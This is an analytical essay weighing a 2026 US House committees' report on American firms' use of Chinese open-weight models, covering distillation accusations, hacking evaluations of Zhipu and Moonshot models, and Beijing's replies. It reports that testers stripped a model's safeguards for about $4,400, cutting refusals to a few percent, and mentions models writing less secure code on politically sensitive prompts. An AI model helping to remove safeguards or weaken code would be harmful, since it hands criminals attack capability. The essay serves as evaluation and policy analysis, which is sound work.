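The first finding has the best support. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. It also uses one to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash estimated replacing one of them could take six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. This estimate weakens the committees' comparison with Huawei's network equipment, which took years to remove.

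The three companies can't represent the whole American economy, and the report describes them as "illustrative, not exhaustive". It also says Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over a year on the leading site for open models, though download counts are only a rough guide to use.

The American company Anysphere built its model Composer 2 on a Moonshot model, but the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. The case shows that American companies' disclosures can be incomplete too, and that a skilled outsider can learn a lot from a product without the company's help.

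The third finding relies partly on a September advisory from the National Security Agency and two other US agencies, which accused six Chinese developers of large-scale distillation through fraudulent accounts and networks that hid who was asking the questions. If the accusation is correct, the developers did copy, but showing that "much" of Chinese progress depends on copying would require training comparable models with and without the copied answers. DeepSeek has publicly said that V3 may have learned from AI-written web pages, which could explain some resemblance between models but not fraudulent accounts.

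The fourth finding is based on real policies. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The committees infer from these policies a deliberate plan to create dependence. But Zhipu had its own commercial reasons to publish its models, and state support and ordinary commercial motives could produce much the same result without a plan.

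The committees also found a Chinese military tender that required DeepSeek and a project that called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. This is good evidence that the army uses the models, but it does little to show that Airbnb's copy of Qwen is dangerous, since an army can use a free model without any help from its developer. The committees accept that running the models on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

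### The tests behind the fifth finding

The fifth finding comes closest to an outside check of developers' security work. In September 2026, an American AI developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model, presumably GLM-5.3, could build complete attacks by itself about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, identified the Zhipu model as the most capable open-weight model for hacking at the time. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox using GLM-5.3 broadly support these assessments.

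The committees concluded that people can no longer assume Chinese models are six months behind in hacking, but their example hardly shows a change. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, five months before September, and British testers had already estimated the gap at four to seven months in July.

Testers also removed the model's safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a little-known news site's account of the report, this cut the model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400. The foreword similarly puts the computing cost at a few thousand dollars. At that price, refusals protect against casual misuse but not a criminal group.

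This weakness probably affects most open-weight models, wherever they come from. To show that Zhipu did worse than an American developer, someone would have to spend the same $4,400 on a model such as Amazon's Ergo. The comparison matters for policy because the committees want the United States to build more open-weight models, and criminals could download those too.

The report also cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. A tester can check for this by asking for the same program many times, with and without the sensitive words, and counting the flaws. Such a weakness would be serious for a company that lets a model write its software. The finding doesn't show that anyone planted the weakness, which could be a side effect of training a model to avoid certain subjects.

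The foreword's most worrying example is from South Korea, where an attacker broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. Public reports say the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. If those reports are right, the danger from downloadable models is no longer confined to tests. The reports don't show how much the DeepSeek model contributed, or whether the attacker could have succeeded with a different model.

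The committees made 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Smalley (2026) notes in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that they also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically. The evidence best supports the bill of materials and the evaluations. Both would be more useful if they covered American models too, since an evaluation of Chinese models alone can't show a buyer which alternative is safer.

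### Beijing's replies

Chinese officials had answered several of these accusations before the report appeared. On July 27, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson said that American claims about distillation lacked factual and legal grounds and called the threat of sanctions "AI hegemony". The spokesperson also said that some Chinese models had been released at nearly the same time as American ones and had reached leading levels of ability. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) also reports the ministry's claim that many American companies use Chinese models for distillation, and that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked their government to keep Chinese open models available.

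Close release dates are some evidence against distillation, because a firm needs time to collect answers from a rival's model and train on them. They don't rule it out, because a developer can start with the rival's previous model or copy only certain skills. American firms may also copy, which would make the accusation hypocritical but not false.

After the agencies' advisory in September, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she had not read the reports and attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026). In August, Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) had called the House investigation politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and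 consumers.

The investigation clearly had political aims, and the committee used the title of its announcement to accuse China of trying to get American companies "addicted". Zhipu still needs to address the measurements themselves. If it believes that its model's safeguards are harder to remove than the testers found, it could publish its own attempt, with the method and the cost, so that others can repeat it.

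### A checklist for Kimi K3.1 Pro

An outsider can ask six questions about any model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good example because it was the strongest open-weight model in early December 2026, and the company had advertised a safety measure.

| Question | What is known | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer publish a result for this exact model by launch? | Moonshot announced that it had reduced the model's hacking ability | A claim, without a before-and-after comparison |
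| Has an outsider tested this version? | Britain's AISI ran it on simulated networks | Yes, for hacking |
| Did a foreign model take the same test? | It did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three networks | Yes |
| Do the protections survive a determined downloader? | The simulated networks measure skill, not how easily someone can remove refusals | Not shown |
| Was there time to react before the weights came out? | Moonshot only hosted the model for 12 days | Yes, but not much |
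| How did the developer respond to earlier problems? | Government testers found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits, and Moonshot announced limits on the next model | With a change whose effect is unproven |

These answers would satisfy a company that wants the model to summarise customer complaints on its own servers, where hacking ability hardly matters. A government deciding whether the model is safe for everyone to download would also need results for biological risks and loss of control, which the tests on simulated networks don't cover. It would want testers to try to remove the model's refusals, as was done with Zhipu's model.

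Outsiders can do some of that work because they have the weights, but only Moonshot can supply the missing comparison in the first row, by testing the model as it was before the company limited it.
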